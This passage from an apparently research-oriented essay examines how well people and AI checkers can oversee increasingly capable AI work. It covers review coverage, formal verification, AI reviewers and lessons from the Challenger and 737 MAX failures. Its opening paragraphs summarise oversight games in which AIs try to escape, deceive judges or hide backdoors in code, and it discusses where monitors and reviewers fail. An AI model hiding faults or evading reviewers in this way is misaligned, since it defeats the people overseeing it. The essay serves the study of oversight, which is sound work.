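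However, the gap doesn't explain all of these low rates. In Wargames, stronger AIs were hardly better at escaping than weaker ones, so the game was probably just hard for the overseer. In Debate, stronger debaters didn't make the judge's job harder either, since each also faced a stronger opponent. Backdoor Code is more worrying, because the attackers improved faster than the overseers. Even there, stronger models were more likely to write a working fault but no better at hiding it.

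People's own abilities will improve slowly if at all, so their chance of success depends mainly on whether stronger AI makes the task harder. In two of these four games, it barely did. But no people took part, and the models were playing simplified games and following instructions to deceive. An engineer who reads an honest design has an easier job, so the success rates can't be used as estimates of the legibility tax.

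Studies of AI checkers on ordinary questions also give mixed results. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), how much more capable the checker was than the model it checked made no clear difference on exam questions or school maths. On trivia, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they knew more facts. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that more capable checkers did much better on problems of medium difficulty but only a little better on the hardest ones. The effect of a capability gap therefore depends on the kind of mistake and the difficulty of the problem.

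### How well people judge work by strong models

Experts can still judge AI work in many fields. Salinas (2026) had 16 American law professors answer questions about contract law and compare the professors' answers with AI answers, without knowing which were which. In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. But these were short answers for students on a subject the professors knew well, so the AI could write better answers without including anything the professors would struggle to understand.

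*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses AI proofs for harder problems, which came from mathematicians' own research and which no leading model could solve when they came out. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. They found errors in 13 of the 16 proofs that the study kept, though nobody knows how many errors all the referees missed.

Nie and colleagues built a tool that searches a proof piece by piece for possible errors, then checks each possible error separately. In all 11 OpenAI preprints they tested, it found mistakes that the company's internal review had missed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions survived. In this case, stronger checking tools helped people judge difficult work by pointing out possible errors.

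Even important results may not get a thorough human check. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. It found no confirmed, unresolved serious error in any main result, but some assessments were much more thorough than others, and reviewers had only partly checked several of the results that the proofs relied on.

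Help from AI can also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Without help, the workers were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the workers were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given 78% accuracy.

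When the workers saw several possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a different kind of help from Google's Gemini, their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The workers did better on items that the AI got right. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and the workers were not experts. Still, the results give reason to doubt that more explanation from AI always makes its work easier to check.

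Elasky and colleagues found that criticism from a stronger model could help a weaker AI judge. In three of five pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them.

A reviewer who accepts AI answers without checking them will look more accurate as AI improves. If a model's accuracy rises from 75% to 99%, so does the reviewer's. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people without specialist knowledge to judge answers about law, surgery and an invented language. The answers came from an old version of GPT-4 and were right 75% of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, the participants were right about 73 to 74% of the time, so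 they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

People can miss errors even in work they are able to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent and were often very confident while overlooking faults that didn't cause an obvious failure. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted. In an experiment described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it. Better explanations alone may not solve this problem, because the teachers were already able to judge the grade themselves.

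### What happens if output doubles every year

Coverage can fall even if people can understand every design they read. Suppose a company's engineers have 1,000 hours a year for reading AI designs. This year the AI produces 1,000 designs, each with a 10,000-word explanation that takes an hour to read. The number of designs then doubles every year, while the reading hours stay the same.

| Year | Designs | Share engineers can read about in full | Words per design if they read about every one | Reading time per design |
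|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 60 minutes |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 8,000 | 12.5% | 1,250 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 | 32,000 | 3.1% | about 310 | 1.9 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 0.1% | about 10 | 3.5 seconds |

To keep coverage at 100%, the explanations must halve in length every year. A single improvement only delays the problem. Hiring twice as many engineers gains the company one year. A sixtyfold cut in length, like the one in the readable Riemann proof, would gain almost six years, but nobody could expect to repeat it on a text that was already concise. Nie and colleagues' tool reduced the invalid solutions that people had to review by 46% on average. If invalid work took up nearly all of the engineers' reading time, that would offset about 11 months of growth.

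Shortening an explanation is harmless while it removes only repetition. Further cuts remove things an engineer needs. A 10,000-word account of the overnight order program has room to mention the two-second pause between batches and explain that the warehouse's computer crashes without it. At 1,250 words, the account might mention the pause but not the reason for it. At 310 words, it may cover only the program's purpose and general method. A ten-word version might be "Sorts overnight orders by region and sends them to warehouses." Anyone could understand that sentence, but it would describe a faulty version of the program just as well, so it is useless for checking the program.

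The engineers could instead read full explanations of 1,000 randomly chosen designs each year. If 1% of all designs had a serious fault and the engineers caught every fault in the ones they read, they would find about ten faulty designs a year, however many designs there were in total. That would give the company a reasonable estimate of how common faults are. But in year five, about 310 of the 320 faulty designs would go unread. Reading the most dangerous designs first would be better if the company could identify them, though it might need AI to do so.

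If the company reads every explanation in full before using a design, it can use only 1,000 of the 32,000 designs in year five. As Amdahl's law would predict, review becomes the bottleneck, and the tax is the value the company loses by not using the other 31,000. That tax keeps growing even though each design takes no longer to read than before. The company can avoid it by using designs that nobody has read, but then nobody there will understand most of its work.

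The strongest case for a growing tax is therefore about coverage. It requires only that output grow faster than the hours people spend reading it, and that explanations not get shorter fast enough to compensate. Output at some companies is already growing quickly. Anthropic's code output, for example, has risen eightfold, although some of that may be padding. The time needed to read each item is harder to predict, because AI can produce more difficult work and also make it easier to read.

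There is little evidence that the accuracy lost to legibility will keep growing. To find out, researchers would have to give several generations of AI the same engineering tasks, with and without a requirement that the same group of people be able to follow the results. Kirchner and colleagues made this kind of comparison for one generation, using school maths. Games and school maths have a clear winner or a known answer, but engineers often have to judge a design before anyone knows whether it will work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that on research tasks without clear answers, human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. An experiment on such tasks could measure how many designs people accept without revealing how much accuracy was lost.

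## How can legibility be made cheaper?

When AI output grows faster than the hours people have to read it, a company can keep up only by spending less reading time, on average, on each piece of work. It can have the AI search only among designs that people can read, ask people to read a specification instead of the work itself, have other AI systems do some of the reviewing, or save close reading for the changes that could do the most damage.

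### Searching only among readable designs

Mario Krenn's early program for designing quantum experiments produced long sequences of optical parts, and physicists sometimes needed weeks or months to understand why one worked. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a later program, THESEUS, that searches among graphs instead. In these graphs, each point represents a photon's path, and each line joining two points represents a possible source of a photon pair. The line's colors represent the photons' states, and its weight is a number that measures how strongly the source contributes. To find the possible results, a physicist looks for every set of lines in which exactly one line ends at each point.

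THESEUS takes a target quantum state and works as follows:

1. Draw every possible line. With six photon paths and three colors, there are 135.
2. Adjust all the weights to minimize (1 − match) + α × (total size of the weights). The match is 1 when the graph produces exactly the target state, and α is a small number that penalizes large weights.
3. If the match exceeds 0.95, remove a line and adjust the remaining weights again.
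4. Stop when repeated attempts fail to find a good match with fewer lines.

THESEUS produces a small graph that physicists can translate into laboratory equipment. One graph solved the problem of creating a state in which six photons all share one of three values. This kind of equipment can't produce that state perfectly, because an unwanted result always appears. In this graph, each wanted result has an amplitude of ω and the unwanted one has ω³. Probability is the square of amplitude, so if ω is 0.1, the unwanted result is 10,000 times less likely than a wanted one. But a small ω also makes the wanted results rarer. Once the physicists saw how the graph suppresses the unwanted result, they could extend the design to more photons without further computing.

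The restriction to graphs did not slow the search. An earlier program had found 51 of 81 test states in 150 hours of computing, and THESEUS found 51 in under 15 minutes. This comparison doesn't cleanly measure the legibility tax, because graphs also allowed a much better search method. THESEUS can also handle only experiments that physicists know how to draw as graphs, and they had found that representation partly by studying the earlier program's puzzling designs.

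In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a short Python program that generates a whole family of designs. For example, a program can draw any regular polygon with N sides by drawing a side and turning 360/N degrees, N times. Someone who reads those two instructions can understand how to draw all of these polygons.

Working out which program produces a given family of quantum states is hard, but running a program to see what it produces is easy. The researchers therefore generated random programs and ran them, using about 50,000 processor-hours to make 56 million training examples. For each of 20 families, they showed the trained model the first three members and let it write programs for four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved six families, including two for which nobody had known a general design.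 For another six, its best program reproduced the three examples but not later members of the family. For the other eight, it failed to match even the examples.

A physicist who checked only the three examples would have accepted 12 programs, six of which were wrong. Testing the fourth member exposed all six. A short, readable program can look convincing and still express the wrong rule, so people need to test it on cases the AI has not seen.

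*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to programs that predict how people and AI models play rock-paper-scissors. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, and scored each program on both accuracy and an estimate of how much effort it takes to understand. The most accurate programs predicted people's moves about as well as a neural network did, and predicted three of the four AI models better. For their analysis, the researchers chose the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best, much as an analyst might pick from a Rashomon set. But people's moves are noisy, so a low legibility tax was likely here, and the result is weak evidence about engineering.

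*Anubuddhi* (2025) describes a system that designs quantum experiments from one-line requests in English. The system makes design easier for physicists and succeeded on 13 standard experiments, but those don't test whether it can find new, readable designs.

Readable code also doesn't guarantee a readable result. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve's users mostly have it write programs that search for a mathematical object rather than describe one. A mathematician could follow every line of such a program and still not know why the object it found works. Explaining that object would take something like proof digestion.

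### Reading the specification instead

With formal verification, a person approves the specification, and an AI revises its program and proof until a proof checker accepts them. Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification cheap, and this has begun to happen.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. This took 102 days, including the time to build their method from scratch, whereas the slightly larger seL4 took 20 person-years. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4. The projects proved different things, so the comparison is rough. The work still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions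 to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

AI is especially good at proofs when people have already divided the problem into small steps. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to replace them. It proved them all in about 380 hours, or just over five minutes each on average. A separate agent then rewrote the proofs in the style of human experts, and the proof checker confirmed that each was still correct. However, people wrote the definitions and lemma statements, and someone still has to understand those.

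Whole codebases were harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write and verify each of 43 codebases. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 codebases. In five cases, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. They then proved all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. Making code easier to verify can therefore make it slower.

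The dollar cost is already low for some tasks. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent solved all 100 tasks in a set of software proofs for $118. Only 89 of the proofs passed under stricter rules about which assumptions a proof may use, so a buyer should check which rules "solved" refers to. Proofs can still dominate a project's effort when AI writes them, as they did for the agent-built compiler in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026).

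An error in the specification survives because the checker never sees what people wanted. It establishes only that

what the program does ⊆ what the specification allows,

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. People want the program to do only things they would accept, and the proof guarantees this only if the specification allows nothing they would reject. Suppose the specification for the overnight order program says that no order in the output may come before one with an earlier delivery date. A program that deletes every order meets this requirement perfectly, because an empty list has no orders out of place. The checker will accept the proof, and a longer or more careful proof would not help.

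Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out a gap of this kind in the xv6 theorem. The theorem limits what the system may print after a user types a command, but a kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy it. They could rule that out by running the kernel. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one program can't see another's data. The proof depends on the official model of the processor, which turned out to have a bug.

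Other gaps come from easily overlooked conditions. The proof in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which took 1,595 agent sessions, does not cover one case in which a program calls the decoder with no input. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer had Claude attack a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files, and a serious memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

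AI can also help write specifications. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a specification generator that got 5 of 188 problems wrong (2.7%), a lower error rate than that of the specifications people had written. But if each of a program's 100 specifications had that chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 were right would be about 7%.

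### Letting AI do the reviewing

A company can also have a second AI system look for faults in a finished change and write comments or a summary, which an engineer reads instead of the code. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT for this purpose in 2024. It found more planted faults than paid human reviewers, but it reported more faults that did not exist. In late 2025 OpenAI described a newer reviewer that it had tuned to raise few false alarms, even though that meant missing some real faults, because engineers start to ignore a reviewer that is often wrong.

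AI reviewers seem to do better when they can run the code as well as read it. In the study of 188 specifications, an AI judge approved seven that were wrong, and automatically generated tests caught two of them. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a similar finding, that running specifications exposes errors AI judges miss. The attack on the compression program succeeded because Claude could run millions of tests, which no human reviewer could have matched by reading.

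Thorough checking of this kind can be cheap. In *Specula* (2026), agents wrote simplified mathematical models of 48 software systems and searched the models for faults. The median cost was $57 per system, and the median time was under four hours.

The most serious risk is that the reviewer makes the same mistake as the author. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes, 50 of which are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Ten get through. A second reviewer that also catches 80%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would reduce that to two. If the second reviewer misses the same faults as the first, all ten will still get through, now with two approvals each.

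*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) shows how a program's error can end up in its specification. Researchers gave models a written requirement and a program that violated it, then asked for a formal specification. Most of the specifications did not accept the faulty program. When one did, it was usually because the model had copied the program's error into it, not because the specification was too vague. For GPT-5.5, copying explained 82% of these cases.

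An AI summarizing a program may assume that whatever the code does is correct. If customers asked for orders sorted by delivery date and the code sorts them by region, the AI may report that the program "correctly sorts orders by region". An engineer who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect a mistake. It should help to show the AI the customers' request before the code, have it write down what the program should do with a few sample orders, and then run the program on those orders.

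### Reading closely where mistakes are expensive

The last approach accepts that people can't read everything carefully. The company estimates how much harm each change could do, reads the most dangerous ones closely, and skims the rest. For a group of similar changes,

expected loss = number of changes × chance of a fault × chance that review misses it × cost of the fault.

Suppose engineers have 500 hours to review 1,000 changes, each with a 2% chance of a serious fault. A fault would cost $100,000 in the 100 changes that affect payments and $1,000 in the other 900. Skimming a change for about seven minutes catches 15% of faults, reading it for 30 minutes catches half, and reading it for four hours catches 90%.

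If the engineers divide their time evenly, every change gets 30 minutes. If they spend 80% of that time on the 10% of changes that affect payments, those get four hours each and the rest get about seven minutes.

| | Loss from payment changes | Loss from other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for every change | $100,000 | $9,000 | $109,000 |
| 80% of time on payment changes | $20,000 | $15,300 | $35,300 |
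| Same, but half the payment changes mislabeled | $95,000 | $14,550 | $109,550 |
| Same, but labels assigned at random | $155,000 | $13,950 | $168,950 |

Reading the dangerous changes most closely cuts the expected loss by about two-thirds without extra hours. But if the company mistakes half of the dangerous changes for ordinary ones and closely reads harmless ones instead, it loses the whole benefit. If it labels changes at random, it does much worse than if it treated them all alike.

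Mistakes of this kind are easy to make, because judging the risk of a change requires some understanding of it. Deleting the two-second pause from the overnight order program would look like a trivial improvement to anyone who didn't know about the warehouse's computer. An AI without that knowledge could delete the pause and label the change safe.

Simple rules can prevent some of these errors. A company could require close reading of any change that affects payments or deletes records, whatever the AI's estimate of the risk. It could also check the labels by reading a random sample of the changes labeled ordinary. If 50 of those 900 are dangerous, a sample of 90 will contain five of them on average. Reading all 90 at 30 minutes each takes 45 hours.

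How easily the company can undo a change matters as much as how likely the change is to fail. If engineers can restore the old version within a minute, a fault that shows up immediately may do very little harm. A fault that corrupts customers' records unnoticed for three months is much worse, because restoring the old program won't restore the records. Engineers can more safely skim a change if it is released to a few customers first, but this only helps with faults that those customers would notice quickly.

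### What people still understand

These approaches differ in what they preserve as well as in what they cost.

| Approach | What people read | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Readable designs | The design itself | Understanding of the whole, if it is small enough |
| Formal verification | The specification | Assurance about the properties it states |
| AI review | Comments or a summary | A record of the check, and understanding of whatever they follow up |
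| Attention by risk | The most dangerous changes | Understanding of those parts |

Reading the design is the only way for people to learn enough to change all of it themselves. An engineer who has only an AI reviewer's approval knows little more than that a check took place.

A company can use different approaches for different parts of the same program. A proof would be enough for an unreadable sorting routine, since its specification is short and complete. The code that communicates with the warehouse's computer is poorly suited to proof, because nobody has written down everything the computer requires. The company would do better to require that this code be readable, have an engineer study it closely, and record the reason for the pause.

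## What happened to earlier costly checks under commercial and schedule pressure?

A company can require engineers to read every change to its payment code closely, but the rule helps only if they still follow it when a release is late. Engineers faced this problem long before AI. Some costly checks weakened under pressure until people died, while others lasted, mostly where the organization that paid for them also benefited from them.

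### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside a joint in one of its booster rockets. Later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed the accident partly on the decline of NASA's safety program.

Before every launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review with four levels:

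1. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready.
2. Project managers at NASA's centers reviewed that hardware.
3. The shuttle program manager collected certifications from every part of the program.
4. NASA's most senior spaceflight officials met about two weeks before launch to approve the flight.

Separate safety and quality staff were supposed to track faults from one flight to the next. All this took a lot of labor and time. The Commission thought such thorough work suited a vehicle still in development, but found that it could not support the number of launches NASA wanted. NASA had promised routine, economical flights, which meant flying often, and it planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, and even that strained its staff. Many contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more.

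NASA kept the review but weakened the work that supported it. The Marshall center, which was responsible for the boosters, lost safety staff as the number of flights rose. At headquarters, only two of the chief engineer's 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25% of their time and the other for 10%. In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring project offices to tell the program manager about flight safety problems and trends. The official who proposed the change later said he had been trying to streamline the system.

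These cuts mattered because the clearest warning came from comparing flights. On the first nine flights, engineers found only one case of O-ring damage in the type of joint that later failed. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the 25th, Challenger's last, had such damage. Marshall's head of quality told the Commission that the trend would have been obvious if anyone had put the data together.

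One check probably made the damage worse. Technicians had doubled the air pressure they used to test the joints for leaks, and this sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings, giving hot gas a direct path to them. Nobody with the authority to stop NASA's higher-pressure test had understood this effect.

### Normalization of deviance

The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections, and the Commission found that the officials who made the final decision never heard about the original recommendation or the objections. Those officials also did not know that O-ring damage had led NASA to place a "launch constraint" on the boosters, or that the booster project manager had waived it six times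 in a row. The Commission thought the officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Vaughan (2004) disputes part of this account. The Commission took the waivers as a sign that managers were ignoring a safety rule. After studying NASA's procedures, Vaughan concluded that a launch constraint required an extra review before launch, not a halt, and that a waiver was a signed record of that review. She attributes the accident to mistake rather than misconduct, because people had mostly followed the rules.

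Vaughan calls the process that led to the mistake the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analyzed it, decided how much was acceptable, and flew again. When that flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent for accepting damage the next time. The Commission also found that NASA and Thiokol responded to growing damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

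Successful flights were weak evidence that this was safe. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. With a 1% risk, it would be 79%. A record of 24 successes is therefore a poor way to tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

The review also hid the problem. Vaughan describes thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review, shrinking to two pages and ten minutes at the top. The summaries left out contradictory data and doubts. The engineers who wrote the charts knew about the damage in detail, but the people with the most authority to stop a launch read something closer to the ten-word description of the overnight order program.

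Money affected which problems got attention. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive reusable booster at sea, but O-ring damage had no serious economic consequences until it destroyed the shuttle.

The two accounts call for different remedies. If managers were breaking the rules, NASA needed to enforce them, but if Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement would have changed little, and NASA needed people outside the project to question what its engineers had come to regard as normal. Vaughan's reading of the waivers is better supported, because she drew on NASA's own written procedures and an archive of more than 122,000 pages. Still, the Commission says that nobody followed a written requirement to tell the program manager about launch constraints.

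NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reported that the agency had reduced the demand for shuttle launches. But in 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam struck it during launch, and investigators again blamed the organization as well as the physical fault. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls Vaughan's earlier book on Challenger prescient for this reason.

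### The Boeing 737 MAX

An American aircraft manufacturer can't sell a new model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it as safe. For more than 50 years, the FAA has let some of the manufacturers' own employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do the same. Delegation lets the FAA employ fewer people, and Boeing's engineers know a Boeing aircraft better than any government inspector could. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

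Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus, its main competitor, was selling a new fuel-efficient aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing. Its managers also rejected an extra speed indicator, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have forced airlines to train pilots in a simulator.

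The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, the software could push the nose down during normal flight.

Boeing made this system harder for others to understand, and the committee's documents show that cost was one reason. According to minutes from a 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so Boeing's staff planned to present it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this. In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS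 from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

Some people at Boeing had noticed the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four FAA representatives at Boeing who knew about this test told the FAA, though the rules did not require them to. Another representative asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing delivered the aircraft still vulnerable to one.

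The representatives worked for the company whose aircraft they were checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Countries around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. HSToday reports that the agency itself checked whether the design changes complied with the rules, instead of delegating that work to Boeing.

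Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is often harsh. But in 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about independence, finding that the arrangement did not ensure that the employees representing the FAA were independent enough of Boeing. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. As with the shuttle, people completed the required steps without the final decision-makers fully understanding what they were approving.

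Penalties had given Boeing little reason to behave differently. In 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases over earlier problems, and up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. The House Committee compares this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations. Even the full $36 million would have been less than 0.05% of that. The grounding hurt Boeing far more, but in 2013 it was only a possibility, while the cost of extra pilot training was easy to predict.

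### Checks that companies kept or replaced

In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to get some divisions wrong. Anyone can check a division by multiplying the answer by the divisor, so customers could confirm the error without understanding the chip or trusting the company. Intel then used formal verification more widely. Proving that a circuit divides correctly takes skilled work, but it protects the company from selling another chip with the same kind of fault. The specification is also unusually clear, because everyone agrees on what division should do.

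Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, justified using formal methods by pointing to the bugs they found and to faster optimization. Formal methods are mathematical techniques, including formal verification, for describing and checking a design. They can speed up optimization because engineers who are afraid of breaking a complicated system often leave slow parts alone, and a precise model lets them check whether a faster version would still be correct. The engineers were judging their own practice, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it explains why a company might keep paying for the work even when no regulator or disaster forces it to.

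Software inspection had a more mixed history. In the formal inspections that Fagan described in 1976, a team reads code at a controlled pace and records the defects it finds. Many companies later replaced this with lighter review, which may have been a concession to pressure or a sensible saving.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a change contains ten faults. A formal inspection takes 10 hours of people's time and finds eight of them, while a lighter review takes two hours and finds five. The formal inspection therefore takes eight more hours to find three more faults, or about 2.7 hours for each. If each missed fault takes one hour to fix later, the lighter review takes less time overall, but if each takes 20 hours, the formal inspection takes much less. If automated tests would catch two of the three extra faults anyway, the eight extra hours find only one. But counting only faults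 undervalues formal inspection, because it ignores the maintenance time that understanding the code can save.

Buyers can also keep a check in place. In 2019 the US Air Force twice stopped accepting Boeing tanker planes because it found tools and other debris inside them, according to the House report. The Air Force could see the fault, its own crews would have suffered the consequences, and it could refuse delivery.

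### Why some checks last

| Check | How easily people could see a failure coming | Who stood to lose most | Who did the checking | How it helped the organization | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle safety program | Only by comparing flights | Crew | Staff under the managers they checked | Prevented rare disasters | Weakened |
| 737 MAX certification | Hard to see from outside Boeing | Passengers and crew | Mostly Boeing employees | Allowed Boeing to sell the aircraft | Weakened, then partly restored |
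| Formal software inspection | Some faults appeared in use | The company and its users | Colleagues | Found faults early | Gave way to lighter review |
| Formal verification at Intel | Anyone could check a division | Intel and its customers | Intel | Helped avoid faulty chips | Grew |
| Formal methods at Amazon | Checks exposed bugs in designs | Amazon and its customers | Amazon | Found bugs and sped up optimization | Engineers defended it as worthwhile |
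| Air Force checks on tankers | Debris was visible | The Air Force | The buyer | Protected its crews | Stopped deliveries |

The checks that best survived pressure protected the organization that paid for them against faults it could see. Although Intel and Amazon checked their own designs, they had good reason to do it properly. On an ordinary day, managers at NASA and Boeing did not see the benefit of a check, and the people most at risk had little say in how thorough it was.

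Independence matters more in that situation, but it is not enough if the checker can't understand the work. NASA had outside safety regulators, but Vaughan notes that they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. The FAA was legally independent of Boeing but depended on Boeing to explain MCAS, and a regulator in that position may not know when to use its power to withhold approval.

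These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since several conditions usually occur together. The sample is also biased, because governments order inquiries after disasters, so the best-documented checks are the ones that failed. Suppose 1,000 projects cut back a costly check and ten of them later have a disaster. Investigators will find a weakened check in all ten, but nobody will investigate the other 990, so the inquiries can't show that only 1% of the projects had a disaster. A 1% rate would be far too high for an airliner but might be acceptable for film-recommendation software.

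Aviation shows why the missing cases matter. The House report acknowledges that flying became much safer over the two decades before the crashes, and that the FAA was relying more on delegation as aircraft grew more complex. Delegation may have slowed that improvement, or it may have helped by letting the people who knew the aircraft best check it. Two crashes aren't enough to tell which, but they show that delegation can fail badly when the delegates don't pass on what they know.

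The comparison with software is closest for faults that stay hidden. A program may run thousands of times a day, so its owners can learn about common faults much faster than NASA could from 25 launches. But if the program is slowly corrupting customers' records, each day that looks normal can make the fault seem less likely, just as each safe landing made an O-ring failure seem less likely.

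## Will competition make AI developers give up legibility?

Intel and Amazon kept paying for expensive checks because the checks protected them. AI developers may have a similar reason to keep their systems legible, but their rivals might gain an advantage by giving up legibility.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep legibility. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

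| | B keeps legibility | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps legibility | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A drops it | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps legibility, A earns 12 by dropping it and only 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 7 by dropping it too and only 5 by keeping it. Dropping legibility is A's best choice either way, and B's too, so they end up with 7 each when they could have had 10 each by both keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

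Now suppose legibility also brings a private benefit of 3 to any developer that keeps it, perhaps because its engineers find faults sooner.

| | B keeps legibility | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps legibility | 13, 13 | 8, 12 |
| A drops it | 12, 8 | 7, 7 |

Keeping legibility is now the best choice whatever the other developer does, since 13 is more than 12 and 8 is more than 7. Without the benefit, a developer gained 2 by dropping legibility, so any benefit above 2 reverses the result. With a benefit of 3, the net private tax is 2 − 3 = −1. Much of the argument about competition therefore depends on whether the net private tax is above or below zero.

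In a middle case, a developer that keeps legibility when its rival drops it loses more customers, and earns 3 before the benefit instead of 5. The benefit raises that to 6, but the developer would earn 7 if it dropped legibility too. If its rival keeps legibility, it still earns more by keeping it (13) than by dropping it (12). Each developer then does best by copying the other, and both might keep legibility for years until one of them drops it.

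### Where the argument comes from

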